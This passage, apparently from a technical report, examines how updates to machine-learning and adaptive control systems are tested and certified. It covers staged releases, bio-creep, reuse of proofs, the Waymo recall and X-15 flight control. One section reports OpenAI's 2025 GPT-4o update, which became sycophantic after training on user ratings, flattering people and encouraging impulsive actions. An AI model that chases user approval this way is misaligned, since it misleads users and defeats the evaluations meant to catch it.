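The candidate then runs in shadow mode, where it receives the same images as the current version, but only the current version controls the truck. Engineers record both outputs and study the cases where they differ. If the fleet makes a million stop-or-go decisions a day and the outputs differ on 0.1% of them, there are 1,000 cases a day to review. Shadow mode shows how the candidate handles real inputs on the real hardware without putting anyone at risk. It does not expose cases where both versions make the same mistake. It also cannot show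 the consequences of the candidate's decisions. If the candidate would have driven off but the current version waits, engineers cannot observe what the worker would have done next.

In a staged release, the candidate takes control of a few trucks before the rest. The right length for each stage depends on how rare the feared failure is. If the new version has a dangerous fault that appears once in 20,000 operating hours, and each truck runs for 100 hours a week, a one-week trial on 20 trucks has only a 10% chance of revealing it. For a 95% chance, the manufacturer needs about 60,000 hours, which take 30 weeks with 20 trucks or three weeks with 200. A shorter stage still limits how many people are exposed to the fault, but a first week without a failure is poor evidence that the fault is absent.

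Finally, the manufacturer keeps the old version ready to reinstall, with the settings and data formats it needs, and decides beforehand who can order the reinstallation and on what evidence. Reinstalling the old version cannot undo harm already done, and it also restores the old fault, so the warehouses may have to ban the new jackets until a better version arrives.

### How approved updates add up to a decline

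A release can pass all of this and still be slightly worse than the one before. Most test plans allow a small loss, because no finite test can prove that two versions are equally good. In a non-inferiority test, a new version passes if the data rule out a loss larger than an agreed margin. If each version is compared only with its predecessor, the permitted losses add up, as in the earlier example of software whose detection rate could fall from 90% to 70% in ten updates. Researchers who study drug trials call this gradual decline bio-creep.

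Larger tests do not prevent it. They measure a loss of 1.9 points more precisely, but 1.9 points is within a two-point margin.

*Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) simulated six policies that a manufacturer might use to approve its own updates. The software sorted patients into two groups and was judged by sensitivity and specificity. A new version was acceptable if neither measure was more than five points below the reference version's and at least one was higher. The policies differed mainly in which version served as the reference.

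The "bad approval count" policy compares each candidate with every version approved so far and keeps the expected number of bad approvals in a 15-round window below 0.2. A variant called "bad approval and benchmark ratios" makes the same comparisons, but a manufacturer that has proved an improvement can then take more statistical risk.

In one simulation, every proposed version was 2.5 points worse than the current one on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, with the two measures taking turns. After 200 rounds both had declined under a careless policy. In another simulation, the proposals improved for 15 rounds and then got worse and better again in ten-round phases, for 100 rounds in total. The researchers ran each simulation 50 times. The table gives the average sensitivity of the version in use at the end:

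| Policy | What a new version must match | Steady decline | Rise and fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | No updates allowed | 78.8% | 69.7% |
| Blind | Nothing | No better than chance | 71.1% |
| Reset | The latest approved version | 71.5% | 80.1% |
| Baseline | The original version | 77.9% | 74.9% |
| Bad approval count | Every approved version | 77.8% | 79.9% |
| Approval and benchmark ratios | Every approved version | 77.7% | 79.9% |

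Under steady decline, the Reset policy lost seven points over about nine updates. Comparing each candidate with the original prevented most of that loss but worked badly in the other simulation, where the original was poor. There, a candidate could match the original and still be much worse than the version in use, and the Baseline policy approved more than 40 versions. A manufacturer therefore needs to compare each candidate with the original and with the better versions it has approved since.

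The strict policies also delay good updates. When the simulated manufacturer kept retraining one model on a growing data set, approving every update gave an average sensitivity of 92.2% over the run, against 82.5% for the bad approval count policy. Sensitivity ended above 95% under both, so the disadvantage of the stricter policy was the extra time patients spent with an inferior version.

In the most worrying result, the better of two versions kept changing over time, and the bad approval count policy averaged 68.7%, worse than the 71.2% from never updating. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) addresses this problem, since the earlier procedures control errors only if all the data come from one unchanging distribution. Feng and colleagues suggest that human experts could review the product thoroughly every couple of years, with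 an automatic rule in between. That seems sensible, although a population can change faster than that.

The researchers designed the proposals used in these simulations, some of them to make the policies fail. The simulations show that bio-creep can happen under plausible rules, but not how often it happens to real products.

### What a comparison with the original costs

Comparing with the original takes more data than comparing with the last version. Suppose both versions run on the same n cases, and let d be the share of cases that exactly one of them gets right. If the two are equally accurate, the standard error of the measured difference is √(d/n). The manufacturer wants an 80% chance that an equally good version passes, and at most a 5% chance that a version two points worse does. The number of cases is then roughly

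n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × d / 0.02² ≈ 15,500 × d.

A lightly retrained model might differ from its predecessor on 2% of cases, so comparing the two requires 310 test cases. After ten updates it might differ from the original on 10%, and that comparison requires 1,550. Only patients who have the disease count when testing sensitivity. If one patient in 20 has it, the manufacturer needs about 31,000 patients to find 1,550 with the disease.

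Controlling the error over a series of updates requires still more cases. Spreading an allowance of 0.2 evenly over 15 proposals leaves each with a risk of 1.3% instead of 5%, which requires about 50% more cases. Feng and colleagues also test each proposal only on data collected after it was made. The original model must still be able to run on these data, so the comparison is no longer possible if the hospital has stopped taking a measurement that model needs.

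### Reusing an old proof

When a developer has formally verified one version of a network, the proof covers the old weights, and repeating it for each release can take a great deal of computing. *Continuous Safety Verification of Neural Networks* (Cheng and Yan, 2020) examines how much of the proof can be reused when the new network is made by lightly fine-tuning the old one, for example with a learning rate of 0.001.

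A developer can reuse an abstraction, a simpler network whose range of outputs covers everything the real one can produce. If the developer has proved the safety property for the abstraction, the property holds for any network the abstraction covers. After an update, the developer needs to check only that the abstraction still covers the new network. If it does not, the new network may still be safe, but the old proof cannot establish that.

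*Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) describes a verifier that reuses the search from verifying the previous version, rather than its result. If a solver cannot settle a property at once, it splits the problem into two cases, one where a chosen neuron is on and one where it is off. It keeps splitting until it can settle every branch, producing a tree of cases. For the new version, the incremental verifier starts from this tree instead of rebuilding it, checks the final branches with the new weights, and splits further only where it can no longer settle a branch.

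A proof found this way is as strong as one built from scratch, because the solver still checks every branch against the new network. Skipping the earlier splits roughly halves the work at best, since a tree with 1,000 final branches has only 999 intermediate problems above them. To reduce the work further, Ugare and colleagues prune splits that contributed little to the old proof and choose new ones based on which splits helped. The two networks must have the same architecture, so a release that adds a layer must be verified from scratch.

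*Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks* (2026) cites one successor to this idea, by Zhang and colleagues, which uses the potential for counterexamples to guide the search.

### Certifying a region of parameters in advance

A developer can also prove a property for a whole permitted parameter region before she trains any update. Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, call such a region a locally invariant domain. Their method works like this:

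1. The developer chooses a property and a limit, such as at least 90% accuracy on the task that the model already performs.
2. She gives every weight an interval that contains its present value. Together, the intervals form a box in parameter space.
3. An algorithm passes each test case through the network with these intervals in place of single numbers. This yields a range containing every output that any weights in the box could produce. A case counts as correct only if the answer is right across the whole range.
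4. An optimiser widens the intervals as far as it can while the worst case stays within the limit.
5. Because the optimiser needs a smooth substitute for accuracy, the developer checks the finished box again with accuracy itself.
6. She trains the update by any method she likes. If a weight ends up outside its interval, she moves it back to the nearest end.

For example, suppose a network has two layers with one weight each, and its input is 2. The first weight may lie between 0.4 and 0.6, so the first layer's output lies between 0.8 and 1.2. The second weight may lie between 0.9 and 1.1, so the final output lies between 0.72 and 1.32. If the network reports a person whenever the output exceeds 0.7, it will report one for every permitted pair of weights. If an update sets the first weight to 0.65, that weight has to be moved back to 0.6.

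The proof covers only a finite set of test cases, but the developer wants to make a claim about all cases like them. For accuracy, the worst-case figure certified on N independent test cases has to exceed the claimed figure by √(ln(1/β)/(2N)), where β is the accepted risk of being wrong. At 95% confidence, a developer who wants to claim 90% accuracy has to certify 93.9% on 1,000 cases or 91.2% on 10,000. An assessor should also ask for test cases that were not used to widen the box, since otherwise the optimiser may have fitted the box to them.

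Passing intervals through the network takes at most four times as much computation as an ordinary run. The main obstacle is that the calculated ranges become too wide in deep networks. For example, if two neurons always output the same value, somewhere between 0.8 and 1.2, and the next layer subtracts one from the other, the true difference is always zero. Interval arithmetic treats the two outputs as independent and gives a range from −0.4 to 0.4. This excess width accumulates from layer to layer. The optimiser therefore leaves almost no room for the early weights to change, so in a deep network only the last layers can adapt.

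In experiments on handwritten digits, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues used a small network with two convolutional layers of eight channels each and one dense layer. It learned the ten digits two at a time. Its accuracy was competitive with that of methods that offer no guarantee, but average accuracy fell in the harder settings as tasks accumulated. On small colour photographs they used ResNet18, a much larger image network, but after the first task they retrained only its final layer. With ten outputs, that layer has about 5,000 of the network's 11 million parameters.

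They also found that the largest box is often not the most useful one. The easiest way for the optimiser to increase volume is to widen the intervals of weights that hardly affect the output while keeping the influential ones fixed. Boxes from early in the optimisation left more room to learn the next task, so they save several and choose among them.

*SafeAdapt* (2026) applies the same method to reinforcement learning. The property is that the system picks a safe action in each state, and the certificate allows for a state to have several safe actions.

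A certified box guarantees only the property that the developer wrote down, and its definition deliberately omits any guarantee that the update learns its new task. Since an average can hide errors in one group of patients, the developer has to certify a separate limit for each group that matters, and every additional limit makes the box smaller.

### The GPT-4o update that passed its tests

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, a language model used in ChatGPT. The new version was markedly sycophantic. It flattered users, but it also endorsed their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

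The update had been through most of the steps above. As OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains, the automated evaluations looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI's written principles for the model discourage sycophancy, but the company had no release test for it and released the update based on the user data.

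The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check. The user trial was a weak safeguard because it counted the same kind of approval that the training had rewarded, so a model that had learned to please people was likely to do well in it.

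The rollback worked better. By Sunday OpenAI could see the problem, and that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The staged release had been too short to help, because all users had the new version within about a day.

OpenAI said afterwards that it was adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It promised to treat problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality as grounds for blocking a release, even when user trials look good, and to give testers' judgement more weight. It also planned an optional early trial for some releases and promised to announce even subtle updates. These changes are sensible, but OpenAI did not say what sycophancy score would cause a model to fail, so outsiders cannot tell how strict the new tests are.

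### Waymo's school-bus recall

American law requires drivers to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. Waymo's driverless cars running software released on 20 August 2025 sometimes stopped for such a bus and then drove on too soon, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with NHTSA, the US road safety regulator.

The cars already had a feature that moved them out of the way of priority vehicles, and it had not caused this behaviour before. The August release changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. With the new predictions, the software could treat a waiting car as obstructing the bus and needing to move. Tests of the prediction software alone could easily have missed this, because the hazard arose in another part of the system, which used the predictions.

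Most of the fleet received the release in mid-September, and Waymo's monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September. NHTSA opened an investigation, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), on 17 October after media reports. Waymo decided on 30 October to issue a correction outside its normal schedule and installed it in stages between 5 and 17 November, finishing eight weeks after the first known case. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles. Waymo knew of 12 citations related to the fault and no collisions.

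The violations continued, and the school district in Austin, Texas, told CBS News (2025) that Waymo had received a 20th citation by 1 December. In early December the district lent Waymo seven buses and a parking lot for a four-hour test, but its transport director told School Transportation News that two or three more violations followed. By mid-January the district had counted 24 violations.

At least one of the later cases had a different cause. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car stopped for a bus and asked a remote assistant whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms, according to the federal accident investigators' preliminary account in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The November correction stopped the software from putting the bus's progress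 ahead of the duty to wait. A test of that correction could pass even if the wider claim that the car stays stopped until the signals end was still false.

NHTSA has since opened an inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the remedy was adequate. Most of the incidents it is examining happened after the remedy was in place, as The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reported. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. It is not yet clear how many of the later violations came from the original fault.

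### When a small change in weights is a small change in risk

A developer may want to argue that an update needs little testing because the weights have barely moved. For a single decision, she can check this. Let m be the distance between the model's score and the decision threshold, and let K be a proven limit on how far the score can move per unit of change in the weights. The decision stays the same if

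K × ‖Δθ‖ < m,

where ‖Δθ‖ is the size of the change. With K = 50 and a change of 0.001, no score moves by more than 0.05. If the threshold for detecting a person is 0.5, a worker who scored 0.58 is still detected, but one who scored 0.52 may not be. If 400 of 10,000 test cases lie within 0.05 of the threshold, up to 400 decisions could change, however small 0.001 sounds.

The argument therefore depends on K and on the margins, and a low learning rate doesn't establish either. It also covers only the model's output. In Waymo's case, a change in the predictions triggered a rule elsewhere in the car, and no limit on the size of the prediction model's weight change would have ruled that out. OpenAI had expected the GPT-4o update to be fairly subtle.

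Small changes can also accumulate, even with a certified box. If the developer certifies one box against a fixed limit of 90% and keeps every later version inside it, the hundredth update has the same guarantee as the first. But if she draws a new box around each version and allows the next to be up to two points worse, bio-creep returns even though every step has a valid proof.

An assessor can reasonably accept a shorter set of tests when the update stays inside a box certified against the original limits, the certified property covers each group and condition in the safety case, and the components that use the output have been tested across the output's whole permitted range. Few large networks currently meet these conditions. The rest still need the full set of behavioural tests after every retraining.

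## What can be proved beforehand about a system that adapts while running

Unlike a batch update, on-board adaptation gives an assessor no finished version to test. The assessor can instead examine the adaptation rule, which determines how the parameters respond to measurements, and the permitted parameter region. The developer has to show that the system stays safe for all parameter values the rule can reach within that region, under any sequence of conditions in the operating domain.

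Control engineers have worked on such proofs for decades. The simplest is only a few lines long, and it fails for reasons that also matter in real aircraft.

### Direct and indirect adaptation

Model reference adaptive control is an example of what Wilkinson and colleagues call direct adaptation, because the algorithm computes the gains straight from the difference between the aircraft's response and the reference model's. In indirect adaptation, the algorithm first estimates physical properties of the aircraft, such as how strongly the elevator turns it, and a separate calculation derives the gains from those estimates.

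An estimate is easier to check than a gain. If the algorithm estimates that a damaged elevator works at 140% of its original strength, something is wrong, whereas a gain of 7 means little by itself. Wilkinson and colleagues warn that with direct adaptation, the developer may be unable to set limits for the parameters or find a safe set of gains to return to. The safety argument may then depend entirely on analysis done before deployment. Yet they also think direct adaptation may be the only way to keep an aircraft stable after damage that its designers did not anticipate.

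Adaptive augmentation is a milder design that keeps a fixed main controller and adds an adaptive correction to its commands. None of these designs can restore control that the aircraft no longer has. If every surface that could raise the nose has jammed, no gain will raise it. The developer therefore has to state which failures a proof covers.

### A proof for one variable

Let x be an aircraft's deviation from the commanded pitch rate, u the controller's command, and x' the rate at which x changes:

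x' = ax + u, with u = −kx.

The number a describes the aircraft. If it is positive, a deviation grows unless the controller acts. Substituting the command gives x' = (a − k)x, so the deviation shrinks once the gain k exceeds a. The designer does not know a and cannot choose k in advance, so she lets the controller raise it for as long as a deviation persists:

k' = γx².

Here γ is the adaptation gain, which sets how fast the controller learns. To prove that the rule works, she looks for a Lyapunov function, here a quantity that can never increase. She picks any positive number m, defines k* = a + m, and takes

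V = x²/2 + (k − k*)²/(2γ).

The first term measures the deviation and the second the distance between the gain and a value that would be good enough. Differentiating gives

V' = xx' + (k − k*)k'/γ = (a − k)x² + (k − k*)x² = (a − k*)x² = −mx².

Since V never rises, neither x nor k can grow without limit. V also cannot fall below zero, and it falls at the rate mx², so the total of x² over all time is finite. Because x cannot change arbitrarily fast, it must tend to zero. The result does not depend on the unknown a, and the software never needs to calculate k*.

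The proof leaves open how large the deviation becomes on the way. In this simple case there is an exact answer, because x² + (k − a)²/γ stays constant. For an aircraft with a = 5, a starting deviation of 1 and a starting gain of 0, the results are:

| Adaptation gain γ | Deviation grows for | Largest deviation | Final gain k |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 s | 5.1 | 10.1 |
| 10 | 0.21 s | 1.9 | 10.9 |
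| 100 | 0.04 s | 1.1 | 16.2 |

All three controllers satisfy the proof, but the first lets the deviation grow fivefold, which might break the aircraft. To calculate these figures, the designer needs a, which she was trying to do without. She can use an upper limit on a instead, but she has to justify it from the physics of the aircraft and the damage she wants to cover. Jacklin (2006), in *Advanced Verification and Validation Procedures and Tools*, made the same point about learning controllers in general. Lyapunov theory can show that the learning errors are bounded, but calculating the bound requires knowing the detailed dynamics of the real system. He added that no method then available could guarantee convergence to the best parameters within a given time.

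The final gain also depends on the aircraft's history. With γ = 10, the same aircraft ends up with a gain of 10.9 after a starting deviation of 1, and 13.1 after a starting deviation of 2. Two aircraft of the same type can therefore have different controller gains when they meet the same gust, even though both have followed the approved rule.

### How noise and delay defeat the proof

The proof assumes a perfect sensor. A real sensor reports y = x + n, where n is noise, so the rule becomes k' = γy². If the noise has a mean square of 0.01 and γ is 10, k rises by about 0.1 a second even when the aircraft is flying perfectly, and the rule never lowers it.

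A higher gain would do no harm if the controller acted instantly, but sensors, computers and actuators take time. With a = 0 and a total delay of 0.1 s, the aircraft follows

x'(t) = −k x(t − 0.1).

A correction that arrives a quarter of a cycle late can keep an oscillation going instead of stopping it. This happens when 0.1 × k = π/2, so the loop is unstable when the gain k exceeds about 15.7. Starting from k = 3, the noise raises the gain to that limit in about 127 seconds. The aircraft then begins to swing about two and a half times a second, the swings raise k faster than the noise did, and the controller cannot recover.

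A one-minute test would miss this. The controller would even seem to improve, because a moderately higher gain corrects deviations faster. The warning sign is a gain that keeps climbing in calm, steady flight.

Controllers that estimate the aircraft's properties have a related problem. They learn by comparing changes in the controls with changes in the response. In steady flight both changes are tiny, so the algorithm fits its estimates mostly to sensor noise. Jacklin's 2008 paper describes two remedies. The controller can keep moving the controls slightly to generate data, which makes the flight less steady, or it can stop learning when the error is small.

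The second remedy is a dead zone. In the example, the controller could leave k unchanged whenever |y| is below 0.3, three times the typical noise. Occasional noise peaks still exceed this threshold. If the noise is normally distributed, they raise k by about 0.003 a second, and the gain reaches 15.7 after 72 minutes instead of two. Widening the dead zone to 0.4 extends this to about 31 hours. However, the controller then no longer adapts to real deviations below 0.4, so a steady disturbance could hold the aircraft almost that far off its target indefinitely.

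A limit on k is more dependable. If the rule stops raising k at 12, noise can never push it to 15.7, however long the flight lasts. The Lyapunov argument still works for the ideal system as long as k* is below the limit. But the controller then cannot handle damage that needs a higher gain, and the delay further narrows the range of damage it can handle. With a = 5, the delayed loop is stable for gains between 5 and 12.7, but with a = 8 it is stable only between 8 and about 11, so if noise had pushed k up to 12, the aircraft would be lost. A limit of 12 is safe only up to about a = 6. The developer therefore has to justify the permitted region for k together with a range of aircraft behaviour, and that justification does not cover damage that takes the aircraft outside that range.

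The proof also assumes continuous time, whereas a flight computer works in steps. If the computer sets the command ten times a second and holds it in between, each step multiplies the deviation by 1 − 0.1k when a = 0. If k is above 20, the deviation grows, even without any other delay. Wilkinson and colleagues therefore recommend discrete-time models for any controller that will run on a digital computer.

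### Five safety objectives

For their example flight controller, Wilkinson and colleagues turned concerns of this kind into five system safety objectives. The table pairs each with evidence they suggest and with a symptom an assessor could look for in test recordings:

| Objective | Evidence | Symptom of failure |
|---|---|---|
| The algorithm is stable and converges | A proof, with its assumptions, parameter limits and longest convergence time written down as requirements | A parameter is still moving when the time allowed has run out |
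| It stays stable and convergent in operation | Limits on inputs and parameters, and monitors for the proof's assumptions | A parameter rests against its limit |
| It controls the aircraft only when appropriate | Defined conditions for engaging and disengaging | The adaptive gains take over on an undamaged aircraft |
| Switching it on or off causes no unsafe jolt | Gradual blending between the two controllers | The control surfaces jump at the moment of switching |
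| It does not adapt to noise or drift away from a good solution | A dead zone, or updates only when the aircraft's motion is informative | Gains change in calm, steady flight |

The developer does most of the work under the first objective. That work includes producing the proof, defining the run-time monitors, and specifying what the system does when a monitor raises an alarm.

The third objective is to protect undamaged aircraft. Jacklin pointed out that a controller with enough authority to rescue a damaged aircraft can also make an undamaged one unflyable if its software malfunctions.

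The fourth and fifth objectives can conflict. Suppose a trigger replaces a gain of 3 with one of 12 while the deviation is 0.5. The command jumps from −1.5 to −6 unless the software phases in the change. Wilkinson and colleagues suggest that the algorithm should also learn before the trigger, so that it does not have to shake a damaged aircraft to learn how the aircraft responds. But the aircraft is usually in steady flight before the trigger, so the algorithm has little except noise to learn from. A developer who uses this approach needs to show that the gains learned before the trigger are good.

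### Why analysis comes before testing

Wilkinson and colleagues rely more on analysis than on testing because they consider the testing problem "insuperable unless guided by analysis". A mathematical model can supply the expected results that a tester needs but cannot otherwise know. It can also expose slow failures such as the gain drift above, which can be found on paper with one multiplication but would take more than two minutes of exactly the right flying to find in a test.

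The same example shows the limits of analysis. The Lyapunov proof was correct, but only for an aircraft with a perfect sensor and no delay. Testing therefore has to establish whether the assumptions hold, for instance by measuring noise, delay and actuator speed on the real aircraft. An assessor can ask for the list of assumptions, then for the test that supports each one.

Two techniques that Wilkinson and colleagues thought necessary did not exist when they wrote in 2016. One is a way to divide learned states into equivalence classes. Testers of ordinary software group inputs that a program handles in the same way and try one or two from each group. For an adaptive controller, they would need to group parameter values that produce the same kind of behaviour. With a = 5 and the 0.1 s delay, the one-variable controller has three such groups. The deviation grows if the gain is below 5 and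 dies away if it is between 5 and 12.7, and the aircraft oscillates if it is above 12.7. A controller with 20 gains, each divided into three ranges, would have about 3.5 billion combinations. The boundaries for each gain would also depend on the other gains, so testers could not draw them separately.

The other missing technique is a measure of coverage for learned states, comparable to structural coverage for ordinary code. A coverage percentage needs a total, which here is the set of parameter combinations that learning can reach. Many combinations will never occur, but nobody had a general way to list those that can. Without such a list, a thousand test flights that all begin with factory settings may look thorough while covering only a small part of that set.

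Their analysis of DO-178C was also incomplete. For some objectives, they ran out of resources before deciding whether an adaptive controller would have special difficulty. They also found gaps in the tools for showing that the compiled program matches its requirements and always finishes its calculations on time. These gaps matter because a proof about the adaptation rule is of little use if the software on the aircraft behaves slightly differently.

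### The X-15

The best-documented flight experience with adaptive control includes a fatal accident. The X-15 was a rocket-powered research aircraft that flew at more than six times the speed of sound and above 350,000 feet. Its control surfaces were powerful in dense air and useless near peak altitude, so no single set of gains suited the whole flight. One of the three aircraft, the X-15-3, received an adaptive controller called the MH-96.

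The MH-96 kept its gain as high as it could by raising it until the control loop began to oscillate slightly. It measured the oscillation and lowered the gain if the oscillation became too large. Unlike the one-variable rule, it could reduce a gain as well as raise it. But it had no proof of stability, and it was designed to operate close to instability.

The X-15's adaptive flight control system worked well for most of the programme. NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) covers 65 flights and reports that the aircraft responded in nearly the same way at almost all aerodynamic flight conditions. The designers did not need accurate knowledge of the aircraft's aerodynamics. The greatest improvement came during re-entry, when flight conditions changed most.

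The flights also revealed two faults. The pilot's commands and other stray signals could look like instability, so the controller sometimes cut the gain just when the pilot needed it. At other times the gain went above the critical value, and mechanical slack and electrical limits then turned the small oscillation into a growing one. Engineers had flown an earlier version with the same algorithm on an F-101 fighter, but those flights did not reveal the difficulties caused by the much greater slack in the X-15's controls. These appeared only when engineers connected the equipment to a full-size ground simulator.

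NASA listed as an advantage that pilots generally did not notice when electronic components failed in flight, partly because the controller compensated. But this compensation can also hide a fault from the people who need to repair it. The controller's gains can reveal such a fault, so maintenance staff should be able to see them.

On 15 November 1967, an experiment on the X-15-3's wing disturbed the aircraft's electrical systems. According to NASA (2015), a commercial motor in the experiment contained a high-voltage part that arced in the thin air. The experiment had flown on an X-15 before without trouble, but only at lower altitudes. *The X-15 3-65 Accident* (Orr, Statler and Barshi, 2014) describes how the aircraft drifted off its heading and went out of control at 230,000 feet near Mach 5.

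In Barshi, Statler and Orr's timeline in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, the spin began at 10:34:01. The pilot, Michael Adams, recovered from it 29 seconds later. Seven seconds after that, the control system entered a limit cycle, a self-sustaining oscillation of constant size. The control surfaces swung back and forth at their maximum rate of 26° a second, which kept the aircraft from pulling out of its dive. The aircraft began to break up at 10:34:54, and Adams died.

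The surfaces' limited speed helps explain how an aircraft can get stuck in such a cycle. A swing from +10° to −10° and back is 40° of travel, which takes about 1.5 seconds at 26° a second. If the controller commands the same swing in one second, the surface falls behind. The delay grows with the size of the commanded movement, so a gain that is safe for small corrections can be unstable for large ones. Engineers can calculate this effect with a describing function, which replaces the limited part with a gain and a delay that depend on the size of the movement. Jeb Orr, one of the engineers who reanalysed the accident for NASA, thought that designers who relied only on simulation might not have found the limit cycle.

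The accident is strong evidence that adaptation can make a bad situation unrecoverable, but weak evidence of how often this happens. Dennehy, Orr and colleagues (2014), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident*, call it the only fatal aerospace accident involving a crewed vehicle with adaptive flight control, but few such vehicles had flown. Adaptation was also one of several causes. A critical cockpit instrument did not show which mode it was in, and ground staff did not tell Adams about anomalies they could see. NASA says people had considered the limit cycle harmless within its own subsystem. An assessor who examined only the controller could have reached the same conclusion.

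### Would a proven controller have saved the aircraft?

Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky simulated the aircraft and its MH-96 in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program* (2008). They represented the electrical disturbance as an 80% loss of effectiveness in the right-hand surface that controls pitch and roll. The simulated aircraft drifted about 15° off its heading, left its planned path near the top of the climb, went into a spin and developed a limit cycle, much as the real one had.

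They then replaced the MH-96 with a modern design. A fixed controller, tuned at ten points along the flight path, provides most of the control, and an adaptive part adds a correction. The adaptation rule contains a term that keeps the parameters bounded. It also distinguishes the error caused by a control surface reaching its limit from the error the controller can learn from. Without that distinction, a controller keeps raising its gains because the aircraft is not responding, even though the surface cannot move further. With the same 80% loss, the new controller completed the flight.

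Dydek and colleagues concluded from this that all of the roughly 200 X-15 flights would have been safe with a modern controller. That goes well beyond their evidence. They simulated one failure, chose its size themselves, and had no recorded data from the accident flight. Unlike in the accident, a planned wing-rocking manoeuvre was not excessive in the simulation, and the aircraft never recovered from its spin. A simple control loop replaced the pilot, so the simulation could not reproduce the confusion in the cockpit. The result does show that a bounded adaptive controller can handle a failure that the older design cannot.

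Jang, Annaswamy and Lavretsky show in *Adaptive control of time-varying systems with gain-scheduling* that all the signals in the new design stay bounded if the commands change sufficiently slowly. For a certification argument, the developer would have to give a numerical limit for "sufficiently slowly" and show that a frightened pilot in a spinning aircraft cannot exceed it, for example because the software limits how fast a command can change.

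### The F-15 and F/A-18 flights

NASA later flew a neural network on a modified F-15. A conventional control law and a mathematical model of the aircraft produced the basic commands, and the network added corrections it learned in flight. To test it, engineers simulated a jammed stabilator, one of the movable halves of the horizontal tail. Pilots then flew the F-15 in formation with another aircraft, both with the adaptation on and with it off.

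Bosworth and Williams-Hayes reported in *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project* (2007) that adaptation generally improved the pitch response, but that the aircraft became prone to roll oscillations sustained by the pilot's own corrections. A proof about the aircraft and the controller does not cover these oscillations, because the pilot is also part of the loop and is adapting too. Wilkinson and colleagues therefore want adaptation to finish quickly enough not to interfere with the pilot's inputs.

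The F-15 project also tried a "confidence tool", which estimates how well the network is working from the variance of its weights. Jacklin showed an example with a 2° stabilator failure in which high confidence coincided with small control errors. The tool is useful because it does not require the correct weights, which are unknown. But it can show only that the weights have settled, and the solution they settled on may be poor.

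In 2013, NASA used an F/A-18 to test adaptive software for its Space Launch System rocket. The software adjusts the gain of the rocket's fixed controller, which is how strongly the controller reacts. It raises the gain when the rocket is far off its path and lowers it when unwanted oscillations appear. The idea of monitoring oscillations comes from the MH-96, but this software does not push the gain to the edge of stability in normal flight. NASA describes the algorithm as simple, predictable and directly related to the stability margins that engineers use for fixed controllers.

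The F/A-18 imitated the rocket's pitch motion over more than 100 trajectories, including extreme ones. According to NASA, the flights advanced the software's readiness, but its account doesn't include failure counts. Even 100 successes out of 100 would show only that the failure rate was below about 3% per trajectory, at 95% confidence. The flights are better evidence about the assumptions than about the failure rate, because they exposed the software to a real aircraft's sensors, delays and structural vibrations.

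### The dispute over L1 adaptive control

Fast adaptation keeps the deviation small but can produce dangerously high gains. In the table for the one-variable controller, the fastest of the three controllers ends with a gain of 16.2, although a 0.1 s delay would make any gain above 12.7 unstable. Developers of L1 adaptive control say their method avoids this trade-off. In her slides on the method, Hovakimyan, one of its inventors, calls this the separation between adaptation and robustness. Wilkinson and colleagues accepted the claim, writing that L1 control guarantees stability and that designers can make adaptation as fast as the hardware allows without reducing robustness.

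The one-variable aircraft shows how the method works. First, rewrite x' = ax + u as

x' = −mx + u + σ, with σ = (a + m)x.

The term −mx is the behaviour the designer wants, and σ collects everything she does not know. An estimator calculates σ̂, its best guess at σ. Cancelling the guess completely, with u = −σ̂, would pass every rapid error in it to the control surfaces. An L1 controller sends it through a filter that lets slow changes through and blocks fast ones:

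u' = −ω(u + σ̂).

The number ω is the filter's bandwidth. The estimator can now be extremely fast, because the filter keeps its jitter away from the surfaces.

Suppose that the estimator is so fast that σ̂ always equals σ. From the first equation, σ = x' + mx − u. Putting this into the filter gives u' = −ω(x' + mx), and therefore, starting from rest,

u = −ωx − ωm∫x dt.

This is a proportional-integral controller with fixed gains and no learned parameter. It stabilises the ideal aircraft whenever ω is greater than a, so the designer still needs an upper limit on a. The delay also matters as much as before. With a = 0, m = 1 and a 0.1 s delay, the loop is unstable above ω ≈ 15. The compromise between speed and robustness remains, but it now depends on the filter instead of the adaptation gain.

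Ioannou, Annaswamy and colleagues were similarly sceptical of the general method. In *L1-Adaptive Control* (2014), they analysed it as a conventional reference-model controller with an added input filter, and disputed that the filter and very high adaptation gains bring the advertised benefits. Annaswamy had worked on the redesigned X-15 controller, so the criticism did not come from people hostile to adaptive control.

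Supporters can reply that an almost linear controller helps certification, because engineers know how to calculate its stability margins. They can also point out that the calculation above concerns the simplest possible aircraft and an infinitely fast estimator. Hovakimyan's slides cite flight tests, including some on piloted aircraft, and NASA has flown an L1 controller on an unmanned, small-scale model of an airliner. These flights show that the method can work, but they don't show that the adaptation was responsible unless a fixed controller with the same bandwidth flew the same tests and did worse.

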